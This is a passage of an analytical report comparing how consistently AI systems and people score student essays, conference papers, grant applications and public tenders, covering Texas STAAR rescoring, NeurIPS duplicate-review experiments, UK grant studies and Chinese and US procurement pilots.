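In spring 2024, the engine gave a first score to all 9.69 million answers in the reading and writing tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, about 28% then went to people:

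| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check on the engine | 10% |
| Unusual answer, such as one with unfamiliar vocabulary | 2% |
| Low estimated chance that the engine's score matched a human one | 16% |

Human markers scored 28% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, and their scores became final. The other 72% kept the engine's scores.

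Some of that 72% received an automatic zero that no person checked. These zeros went to blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays mostly copied from the passage or question. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays received an automatic zero, the highest share of any grade.

The human scorers study sample answers at every score, practise on others, and must then pass a qualifying set (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023). During the test period, the agency's contractor retrains the engine on that spring's human scores and runs it again on every answer. This calibration keeps the engine in line with how people are scoring the current questions.

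For each question, the agency compares how well the engine agrees with a human marker to how well two human markers agree with each other. The engine's exact agreement may be at most 5.25 percentage points lower, and its quadratic weighted kappa at most 0.10 lower. Its average score must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. For total essay scores, which have no equivalent figure for two human markers, the kappa must be at least 0.70. The agency reported that every question met its criteria on the random sample. These measures are averages across students, so an engine that passes can still give an individual student a badly wrong score.

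### What happened when Texas schools asked for rescoring

In Texas, a district or parent can ask for a person to rescore a STAAR test. This costs $50 only if the score stays the same, and the score can't go down. Statewide requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune. In 2026, more than 13,300 scores went up, or about 21% of those that schools challenged.

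The 21% figure doesn't show that the engine is unreliable, because rescoring could raise a similar share of results if people had done all the original scoring. If two equally strict people agree exactly on 60% of tests, the second will give a higher score than the first on 20% and a lower score on 20%. Texas ignores the lower scores, so rescoring a random set of these tests would raise 20% of the results. Districts also choose which tests to submit, and have good reason to pick those whose scores are most likely to rise.

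Of the scores that went up in 2026, the engine had originally given 58% and people 42%, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. If districts had challenged human and machine scores in proportion to their numbers, the human scores would have been about twice as likely to rise. But people receive the borderline and unusual answers, which are harder to score consistently, so this difference doesn't show that the engine is the better scorer.

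Some results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary noise. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up, compared with 28% for all grades at that stage of the review. If the original scorer and the rescorer were equally strict, fewer than half of a random set of scores would rise. Districts could get a higher share by carefully choosing which tests to submit, but changes this large suggest that something was wrong with the third-grade scoring. Automatic zeros are one possible cause, though the figures don't show what the original scores were.

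An agency official told one superintendent that such changes reflect the variability of judging writing, not automated scoring itself. A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025 and ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The agency's random sample is better evidence about the engine than the challenges are, because nobody selects the answers in the hope of a higher score and the human score can be higher or lower than the engine's. But the challenges did change individual students' results. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests the district submitted, and seven students moved from a fail to a pass in English. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50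 on a second opinion. Two students with the same wrong score could end up with different results if only one had a district willing to pay.

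## Peer review and grant assessment: AI compared with human reviewers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. The papers were chosen at random, unlike the tests in the Texas rescoring requests. These experiments show how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper, so they provide a human benchmark for AI reviewers.

### Two committees for the same paper

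Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 they copied 10% of the submitted papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The committees didn't know about the experiment. The table covers the 882 copied papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out.

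| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Each accepted about 200 papers, but only 99 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had decided.

If both committees had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The 2014 experiment was smaller but gave similar results.

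| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa implied by these rates | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23.0% could be too high or too low, depending on what counts as a disagreement. Area chairs had marked many of the disputed papers as borderline, and treating those borderline papers as agreements would lower the figure to 16.0%. But 118 other papers were counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those 118, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

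The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentations, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Noisy reviews are enough to explain nearly all of this disagreement. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, which would produce disagreement on about 22% of papers if the scores followed a bell curve. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found that most papers that year had four reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single reviewer's reliability was therefore about 0.26, and a committee would need about 26 reviewers to reach 0.9.

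Huang also estimated how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, which publishes its reviewers' scores. The method separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend even though submissions grew 24-fold. They may be slightly low, because the method gave 21.9% for committees of four, compared with the 26.6% that NeurIPS actually found.

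Grant reviewers don't agree any better. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, cite a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. They also cite a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, who found low agreement among reviewers of the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

### How closely AI ratings match reviewers' ratings

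In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They report agreement of 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.34 among the human reviewers on ICLR papers, and 0.26 and 0.24 on NeurIPS papers.

The GPT-5 figures are Krippendorff's alphas for the human reviewers and GPT-5 together, so they don't directly measure GPT-5's agreement with the humans. With four humans and one AI, 6 of the 10 pairs consist of two humans. If alpha were a simple average over pairs, GPT-5's agreement with a single human would be about 0.39 on ICLR and 0.29 on NeurIPS.

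GPT-5's scores would then match a reviewer's slightly better than another reviewer's do. Human reviewers are a noisy benchmark and so easy to beat, though Żurawicki and colleagues call this result remarkable. A scorer that captured exactly what ICLR reviewers' scores have in common, with no random error, would correlate at about √0.34 = 0.58 with each reviewer's scores.

Most of GPT-5's advantage also came from older papers. Adding GPT-5 to the panel raised alpha by 0.02 to 0.08 for papers from 2021 and 2022, but by less than 0.01 for papers from 2024 and 2025. Reviews of the older papers had been public for years, so some of them may have been in GPT-5's training data.

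The other four models lowered the panel's agreement. DeepSeek-V3 reduced it the most, to 0.14 on ICLR and 0.12 on NeurIPS, because it gave so many papers an 8. A small model trained to write reviews came much closer to the humans, at 0.32 and 0.22.

Only GPT-5 gave reasonably similar ratings under two different prompts, with an alpha of 0.76 on ICLR and 0.47 on NeurIPS. The other models' alphas were close to zero or negative. With those models, a paper's rating would have depended more on how the conference worded the prompt than a NeurIPS paper's outcome depends on which committee reviews it.

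Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested newer models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* They chose 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics: 100 accepted as oral presentations, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once. All three models rated accepted papers higher, on average, than rejected ones.

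The published test statistics fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the 200 and 100 stated in the paper. If the smaller sample is correct, GPT-5.4 rated an accepted paper above a rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. The human reviewers' average rating did so 92% of the time, but the conference had used those ratings to make its decisions, so a second human committee would have scored lower.

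Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also found that humans rated oral papers higher than posters, while none of the models separated the two groups. They conclude that the models missed a finer distinction. This conclusion has the same problem. The NeurIPS committees agreed on only 3 of their top papers, so a new group of humans might have missed the distinction too.

Gemini rated papers more leniently than the other two models did. Its median rating was 8 for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones, compared with 6 and 4 for the other two, so splitting a conference's papers between models would be unfair.

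Reviewers also notice different faults, which may explain some of their disagreement. Human reviewers in this study mentioned computing costs more often than the models did, while the models more often mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) pooled the flaws that human reviewers and AI systems found in 600 papers. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws in this pool, and DeepReview, an AI system, found 35%. These figures are rough because another AI model decided which flaws were real.

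### Papers written by AI

If AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers, they will score comparable papers differently depending on whether a person or an AI wrote them. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking 100 human-written ICLR papers and having DeepSeek models write papers with the same keywords. A DeepSeek reviewer gave the AI-written paper the higher score in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%. Other companies' models showed the same preference.

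AI-written papers scored slightly higher on average than human-written ones, at 6.21 versus 5.94 on a 10-point scale. But, as with the hedged and confident papers, the scores clustered near the acceptance threshold, which was 6 here, so 78% of the AI-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human-written ones.

It seems unlikely that the AI papers deserved higher scores, because the AI had made up their results by predicting what its experiments would show instead of running them. Li, Gu and colleagues also asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had favoured the AI paper most strongly. People chose the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

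The human comparison is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers. The percentages are consistent with 30 judgements, 17 for the human papers, 10 for the AI papers and 3 ties. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The 15 pairs are also the ones where the AI reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake. Still, people didn't share the AI reviewer's strong preference for the AI papers.

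Some of the preference may be a reaction to better writing. When an AI edited 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. People may like such edits too. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise 364 papers, and at least two of three human judges preferred the revised version in 79% of cases. Favoring clearer writing is a bias only to the extent that a conference's criteria don't include clarity.

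### When two AI committees agree

Zhao and colleagues also applied the NeurIPS design to AI committees. A model reviewed each paper, then a judge model compared papers in pairs, up to 20,000 times. The researchers used the results to rate each paper and counted the top 25% as accepted. They ran each of four models twice: OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

Pairs of committees from the same model family disagreed least. Many pairs from different families also disagreed less than the human committees had, but some disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the level expected by chance at this acceptance rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI reviewing is more reliable and less random than human review.

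But two runs of one model aren't two committees in the NeurIPS sense. They measure repeatability, whereas the human committees consisted of different people.

Suppose 30% of the variance in AI scores comes from differences between papers that all models detect, 60% from quirks specific to each model, and 10% from random variation between runs. Two runs of the same model then have a correlation of 0.9. If each run accepts the top 25% of papers, the two runs disagree on 11% of all papers. Two different models have a correlation of 0.3 and disagree on 31%. A conference that tested only one model would think it had halved the human disagreement rate, even though two equally suitable models would disagree more often than two human committees do.

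How arbitrary AI review is compared with human review therefore depends on whether the choice of model is treated as fixed. Once a conference has chosen its model, rerunning the process would change few decisions. But authors could fairly object that the conference might have chosen another model, and that half of the accepted papers might then have been different.

At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected, so it made sense for authors to resubmit elsewhere. If every conference used the same model, it would probably reject the same papers each time. In Li, Gu and colleagues' simulation, 5% of the human-written papers, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024, still failed after five rounds of revision guided by the AI's reviews. All of the AI-written papers passed within two rounds.

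A better test would measure whether an AI committee agrees with a human committee as often as a second human committee does. The duplicated NeurIPS papers would suit this well, although the reviews of many rejected papers are private. A conference could also repeat the experiment and add an AI committee to the two human committees.

Zhao and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. They searched for criteria that would predict how many citations a paper received, and the best version had an average error of 1.92 citations, compared with 5.3 for predicting the average for every paper. However, the papers in their dataset averaged only 2.07 citations. For papers like these, predicting zero every time would have an error of 2.07, nearly as good as the AI's, and predicting the average could not have an error above 4.14. Something is wrong with the comparison unless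 the test papers had far more citations than the rest.

### Grant applications

Thelwall and colleagues had AI models score 2,267 applications to four UK funding calls from 2023, two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The funders required the researchers to work in a secure environment without internet access, so they used small and medium-sized models that could run there. Gemma 3 27B did best, with each application's score averaged over ten differently worded prompts.

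UK funders first send applications to expert reviewers, and a panel then scores the shortlisted ones. The table shows the average rank correlation between the AI and one person, and between two people.

| Call | AI and a reviewer | Two reviewers | AI and a panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
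| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four calls, the AI's scores correlated less with individual reviewers' scores (0.19) than two reviewers' scores did with each other (0.24). The AI's correlation with the reviewers' average was higher, at 0.26, but the whole increase from 0.19 would be expected because averaging the scores of the three reviewers per application reduces noise.

The AI was therefore a slightly worse reviewer than the humans, even though its score was an average of ten runs and each human scored an application once. However, it saw only the two sections on the project's vision and approach, while the human reviewers also saw those on the team, the budget and ethics.

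None of these correlations is high enough to separate similar applications. When Gemma had to pick the better of two applications, it agreed with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlations imply that a human reviewer would do only slightly better, matching the average of two others about 60% of the time, compared with about 58% for the AI.

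The gap was much wider for panellists, who agreed with one another more than twice as well as the AI agreed with them. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may use the scale more consistently. But panellists also read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so anchoring may have made their scores more similar. The AI did not see those comments. A fairer comparison would have panellists score some applications without seeing the reviews.

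### Scores based on a summary alone

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had six models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The mean correlation between a model's scores and the experts' average scores was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 0.33, and averaging scores across models seemed to raise the correlation slightly.

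Sandström and Thelwall put the AI's best correlation at 56% of the correlation between two expert panels, which was 0.62. But only 26 applications had scores from two panels, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 runs from 0.32 to 0.81. The AI's best correlation could be anywhere from less than half of the panels' correlation to about equal to it.

Gemma's correlation was 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it was also given the main text. The sample is too small to show that the main text made the scores worse, and across the models neither form of input was clearly better. Sandström and Thelwall describe scores that barely depend on the main text as "pattern-based guesses".

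Guesses based on a summary can still be useful. A summary may show that the question is unoriginal or the method fashionable, and these may predict how experts will score the rest of the application. A funder that only wants to find the weakest tenth of applications might not care how the model finds them.

But two applications with equally good summaries may have very different methods. An AI that relies on the summary would give them similar scores, and the applicant with the more careful design could reasonably object. A funder could test for this by adding a serious flaw to the method described in the main text of some applications while leaving the summary unchanged. If the score doesn't fall by more than its usual variation between runs, the AI isn't assessing the method. Larger models may do better on this test than the medium-sized ones in these two studies.

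The Swedish applications also show why matching the experts can be the wrong goal. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed the same applications in 1997 and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An AI that matched the experts' scores exactly would have reproduced this difference.

### Comparing every pair of proposals

Funders mainly need a ranking, and a model can produce one by comparing proposals in pairs. Ding and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash for 20 rounds of applications to use instruments at a neutron research facility in Tennessee. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that

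P(proposal i beats proposal j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If one proposal has a strength of 3 and another has 1, the first should win 75% of the time. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the results.

The rankings correlated with the human rankings at between 0.2 and 0.8, typically around 0.6, which was much higher than in the UK study. Chance could account for much of that range, because a round often had only 30 to 50 proposals. With 40 proposals and a true correlation of 0.6, estimates between about 0.35 and 0.77 would be normal.

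Some choices in the analysis also favoured the AI. The researchers broke ties in AI score by ranking the proposal with the higher human score first, which makes the two rankings look more alike. They also report that every correlation reached at least 0.5 after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differed most, but removing disagreements always raises agreement. They don't report swapping the order of proposals within pairs, so position bias may have affected the results.

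Ding and colleagues then checked which accepted proposals had led to publications. On a measure where a random ranking would average 0.5, the AI scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47 for one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 for another. The researchers conclude that the AI was no worse than people at finding productive proposals, which is true, but neither did clearly better than chance. The test covers only accepted proposals, so it can't show whether the reviewers were right to reject the others.

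### What conferences and funders have tried

The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses language models to screen research proposals. As Sandström and Thelwall describe it, the lowest-scoring proposals go to two experts for a quick review. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the AI and both experts judge it weak. All other proposals get a full review by three experts. This process has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. Requiring both experts to agree also limits the harm from an AI score that is too low, but a weak proposal that the AI overrates goes on to full review.

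Conferences have mostly used AI to help people rather than to score papers. In a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI suggested improvements to reviewers' drafts. Sandström and Thelwall report that 27% of the reviewers who accepted the feedback changed their reviews. Zhao and colleagues report that the suggestions made reviews more specific, and that 70% of surveyed authors revised their papers after using an AI checklist at NeurIPS 2024. They also mention a pilot at AAAI 2026, another AI conference, that gives authors an extra AI-written review. The reported results concern the quality of reviews and papers, not whether comparable papers get the same decision.

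A conference that wants to measure consistency could repeat the NeurIPS experiment and add an AI review to some committees. It would have to avoid giving both committees the same AI review, because that would make them agree more even if the review were worthless. Suppose each committee has four reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.26, and the organisers add a fifth score, drawn at random but identical for both committees. The correlation between the committees' averages would rise from 0.58 to 0.64, but each average's correlation with the human reviewers' shared view of quality would fall from 0.76 to 0.72.

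## Tender evaluation: AI compared with procurement teams

Public buyers have much less evidence about AI scoring than universities or conferences do. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that little research has focused on AI in public procurement. The main study of AI bid scoring covers 123 bids, compared with 761 essays in OpRaise's marking study and 882 papers in the second NeurIPS experiment. Most other figures on AI bid scoring come from the organisations that run the systems.

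### How a team scores a bid

Evaluation usually starts with mandatory requirements, such as a certificate or proof of insurance. The procurement team normally rejects any bid that fails one. It then scores the remaining bids on quality and price, using weights from the tender documents.

Each quality criterion has a scale with a description for each score. In GCA's example, a 0 means the bidder gave no evidence of the required expertise or experience, and a 1 means the evidence is weak or incomplete. Scoring price usually takes no judgement. Under one common formula, the cheapest bid gets all the price points, and every other bid gets a share equal to the lowest price divided by its own.

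Suppose quality carries 60% of the marks and price 40%, and evaluators score each of four quality criteria from 0 to 5. Bidder A bids £1,000,000 and bidder B bids £900,000.

| Criterion | Weight | Value of one step | A's score | B's score | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery plan | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Team | 15 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Risk management | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
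| Social value | 15 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Price | 40 | – | – | – | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 84 | 83 |

A wins by 1 point. Risk management carries only a tenth of the marks, but if B had scored 4 for it, B would have won by 85 to 84. One step on a 0–5 scale is worth a fifth of the criterion's weight, so a one-step change on any criterion weighted above 5% can overturn a 1-point lead.

An AI scorer can therefore pick the wrong winner quite often even if most of its scores are right. Suppose the scores in the table are correct, and each of the eight quality scores independently has a 10% chance of coming out one step too high and a 10% chance of coming out one step too low. B will then win about 34% of the time and tie about 5%. If A deserved to win by 10 points, B would win only about 0.5% of the time with the same error rates. An evaluator should therefore report how often the winner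 changes between runs, with a separate figure for close competitions.

### How far evaluators disagree before moderation

After the evaluators score the bids independently, the moderator looks for problems such as vague reasons, reasons that don't match the score, and comments about matters outside the bid. GCA says moderation should stay open until everyone is satisfied with the scores. Three evaluators who gave 3, 3 and 3 can reach the same agreed score as three who gave 2, 3 and 5.

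UK buyers must keep their evaluation records for at least three years, but in their notices to bidders they explain the final result, not each evaluator's first score. Readers can't calculate from the award documents alone how well the evaluators agreed. Buyers could help by publishing anonymised scores from before moderation.

Some indirect evidence comes from a Portuguese fund that helps small companies expand abroad. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, give figures for eight reviewers who assessed 764 applications without AI. Seven accepted 93% to 100% of the activities that companies wanted funding for, while the eighth accepted 64%. The eighth may have been harsher or had weaker applications, since each reviewer assessed a different set and this one had only 17.

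Bribery, as well as noise, can distort a panel's scores. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) describes a lighting contract in the Chinese city of Jiangshan that attracted 26 bidders. Years later, software found that the winner's evaluation scores were well above average although its credentials were unremarkable. Investigators then established that the company's owner had paid a 500,000-yuan bribe. An AI scorer that matched the panel's scores exactly would have chosen the same company.

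### Three models and 123 Ohio bids

*Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?* (McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo, 2026) compared AI scores with those of experienced procurement professionals on 123 proposals. The proposals came from 31 procurements of complex IT services that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1 scored them repeatedly.

The models did best on compliance, according to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, a summary of the study. When they judged whether a bidder had the required certifications, met the specifications and supplied the right documents, their scores were fairly stable and agreed fairly well with those of the human evaluators. Their scores varied much more on qualities bidders used to set themselves apart, such as innovation, past experience and their approach to the work. On these, the same prompt could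 give the same proposal noticeably different scores.

This pattern limits how much of the decision a buyer can hand over to AI, because most serious bidders meet the minimum requirements and the winner depends on the other criteria. McKinley and colleagues recommend using AI to screen bids and having people judge what distinguishes them. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) similarly argues that a system that recommends what sets bidders apart needs more oversight than a rules-based compliance checker.

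Supply Chain Now gives no figures for agreement or volatility. If nearly all the bids met the requirements, a program that passed every bid would also have looked stable and mostly agreed with the team. Kappa, or the share of non-compliant bids that each model caught, would show whether the models did better than such a program.

The study also can't show whether people would be any steadier, because procurement teams normally score a bid only once.

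Buyers most need to know how often an AI would choose the same winner as the human team, and 31 procurements are too few to estimate that rate precisely. If a model picked the team's winner in 19 of them, or 61%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 76%.

All three models date from early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. Current models may give more stable scores, but finding out would require repeating the test.

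### Treating unstable scores as a warning

McKinley and colleagues suggest that managers treat large variation in an AI's scores for a proposal between runs as a sign that the proposal may contain something ambiguous or complex that a person should look at.

Evidence from marking gives this idea mixed support. Korthals and colleagues' mixed group of models was good at flagging answers for human review, but the models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested were almost as self-consistent when they were wrong as when they were right.

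Scores can also vary simply because of rounding. If a model rates an answer at about 3.5 but can only give whole numbers, it may alternate between 3 and 4 across runs. Averaging several runs would deal with this at a lower cost than human review.

Errors that the AI repeats every time are a bigger problem, because they produce no volatility. John Belden, a consultant whose firm sells advice on large IT contracts, describes asking a language model to review a contract that included "off-ramps", points at which the client could leave. The model praised them as a significant advantage for the client, although their conditions made them extremely hard to use and the contract restricted the client's ordinary termination rights. A model misled by reassuring wording could easily make the same mistake in every run.

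AI may make the opposite error with unusual proposals. In *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026), a newspaper report on AI bid evaluation in Zhejiang province, China, an engineer warns that AI may underrate innovative designs that go beyond its historical data. No warning would appear if the AI gave such a design a 2 every time.

Bidders may also learn to write tenders that AI consistently scores highly. Belden cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of proposal teams had used generative AI to respond to tenders. He also cites a study of job applications in which self-promotional wording that added no qualifications sometimes moved a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Two equally capable bidders could therefore get different scores because one was better at writing for an AI reader. Beriro suggests in *AI and procurement* that if bidders all use similar tools on the same tender documents, their answers may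 become nearly identical, and evaluators will need scoring methods that can detect small differences. Close scores would then become more common, and more contracts would be decided by a single step on the scoring scale for one criterion.

Sending only the volatile answers to a person can be unfair to bidders. If the human evaluator is harsher than the AI, a bidder whose answer is flagged will lose marks that its competitors keep. To avoid this, a person should score every bidder's answer to a question if any of them is flagged. With four bidders and a 20% chance that each answer is flagged, a person would have to score 59% of questions (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming the flags are independent. The buyer would then save much less time than the 20% figure suggests. As in marking, people should also blind-score a random sample of the unflagged answers.

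### Two Portuguese systems for funding applications

Marques and colleagues describe two systems in live use and give more detail about testing than most public bodies do. Both systems use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and deal with funding applications, not tenders.

One AI tool helps reviewers at the fund for companies expanding abroad. It summarises applications, looks for inconsistencies and suggests scores for some sections. On 764 past applications, GPT-4o agreed with individual reviewers 58% to 85% of the time on whether an activity qualified for funding. The average was 78%, weighted by each reviewer's number of applications.

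That is a poor result, because the reviewers accepted nearly everything. With the same weighting, a program that accepted every activity would have agreed with them 94% of the time, and it would have agreed with each of the eight reviewers more often than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o also labelled activities as marketing or organisational. Its labels matched the applicants' own 90% of the time, but matched the reviewers' only about 70% of the time. The reviewers matched the applicants about 69% of the time. For every 100 activities, then, the reviewers changed about 31 of the applicants' labels and GPT-4o changed 10. If there were only two labels, GPT-4o made just 5 or 6 of the reviewers' 31 corrections, which is fewer than a fifth. An AI scorer that accepts applicants' own descriptions this readily would reward bidders who describe themselves favourably.

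The paper's most impressive agreement figure, a similarity of 0.99 between the AI's summaries and the reviewers' (1 means identical), is also its least informative. The reviewers wrote their first set of summaries without AI, which gave a similarity of 0.77, and their second set with the tool's help. Marques and colleagues say the rise shows that the tool helps reviewers standardise their evaluations, but it probably means that the reviewers kept most of the AI's text.

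The other system checks claims for home energy improvements. It handled about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven documents each, comparing details such as the amount on an invoice with what the applicant had entered. In a test on about 7,000 details from 200 applications, 88% of its results were correct, 5% contained minor errors, 4% were misreadings and 3% were false alarms. Missed discrepancies rounded to 0% of the results, which could still mean up to about 35 of them.

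After the system launched, reviewers' productivity rose by 20%, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues suggest that reviewers made fewer mistakes and treated cases more consistently. That is plausible, but appeals would also fall if reviewers gained experience or approved more claims for other reasons. A trial that randomly assigned claims to reviewers with and without the system could separate these causes.

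### Government pilots and their headline figures

The Georgia Technology Authority tested an AI tool on bids for a multi-million-dollar IT modernisation project in 2025. The tool rates each answer on a six-level scale from "no response" to "excellent", quotes evidence from the bid and explains the rating, which evaluators can then change. In its award entry, *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement*, the agency claims "over 90% consistency in scoring", about 50% less evaluation time and about 30% less bias.

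The entry doesn't define "consistency". It could mean that the tool repeated its own ratings, that it matched the evaluators, or that its ratings followed the criteria. If it means agreement with evaluators who saw the tool's ratings before finalising their own, anchoring would raise the figure. The entry gives no sample size and describes the bias figure only as "based on scoring patterns". It lists "empirical validation" among future improvements, so these figures are best read as the agency's claims about its own project.

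US federal agencies have no acquisition rule on how to use AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The Defense Department is using it more often. Robles (2026) reports in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* that one company has already sued over an Army contract.

Chinese authorities have gone further, mostly by having AI do the objective checks. In Shijiazhuang, a system checked 18 objective items in construction bids, and five experts confirmed or changed the results. According to 河北新闻网's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光* (2026), this took less than an hour and a half for 29 bidders, and an official estimated that it would take at least three hours by hand. These times don't measure how often the AI and the experts agreed. In Guangzhou, AI awards the objective marks on some construction tenders and experts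 check them. 陈 (2026), in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑*, reports an accuracy above 93% but doesn't say how the operator measured it.

Hainan has gone furthest in using AI to evaluate tenders. It used AI for the whole evaluation in a procurement of multifunction printers, according to 中国政府采购报's *海南首例政府采购全流程AI评审落地* (2026). Printers are easier to evaluate than Ohio's IT services because buyers can check most of their features against a specification.

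Zhejiang's system for water projects is the most ambitious of those that leave the scoring to experts. It uses Alibaba's Qwen model and more than 2,000 evaluation rules, which over 30 water specialists helped write. In one tender with 288 bidders, it took 29 minutes to check every bid against 122 compliance points. 吉 reports an accuracy of 99.9%.

Even at that accuracy, the system would make about 35 mistakes in 35,136 checks, if the figure applies to each point separately. If the mistakes are independent, about 11% of bidders would have at least one. A single mistake on a mandatory requirement could remove a good bidder from the competition, so the experts' confirmation matters, especially for bids the AI marks as failed.

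The Zhejiang system gives experts an assessment to refer to for the technical part of a bid, but doesn't award the marks. In one pilot, the experts' scores deviated from the AI's assessment by an average of 5.1%. This was more than 75% lower than before they had its help, so the earlier deviation must have been above 20%.

The fall shows how much the experts moved towards the AI, not whether the AI was right. The experts could see the AI's assessment before scoring, and the authorities use large deviations from it to supervise experts, which gives them a reason to stay close to it. Officials want to limit experts' discretion partly because bidders have bribed them, and a common reference point may help. But if the AI underrates an unusual design, the same pressure will discourage experts from correcting it. To learn how closely the experts and the AI agree independently, the province could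 have the experts score first without seeing the AI's assessment, and keep those scores out of any supervision.

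## Deciding how much consistency is enough

Even if Zhejiang ran that experiment and learned exactly how closely its AI and its experts agree, officials would still have to decide whether the agreement was close enough. The experiment might show that two equally good bids get different results 8% of the time, but whether 8% is acceptable is a value judgement. Whoever has the authority to make that judgement should do so before seeing the results.

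There are three main kinds of standard. A fixed threshold is a number the scorer must reach on any task. A parity standard requires the AI to do about as well as people. An outcome standard limits how often comparable cases may end up on different sides of the cut score.

### Fixed thresholds

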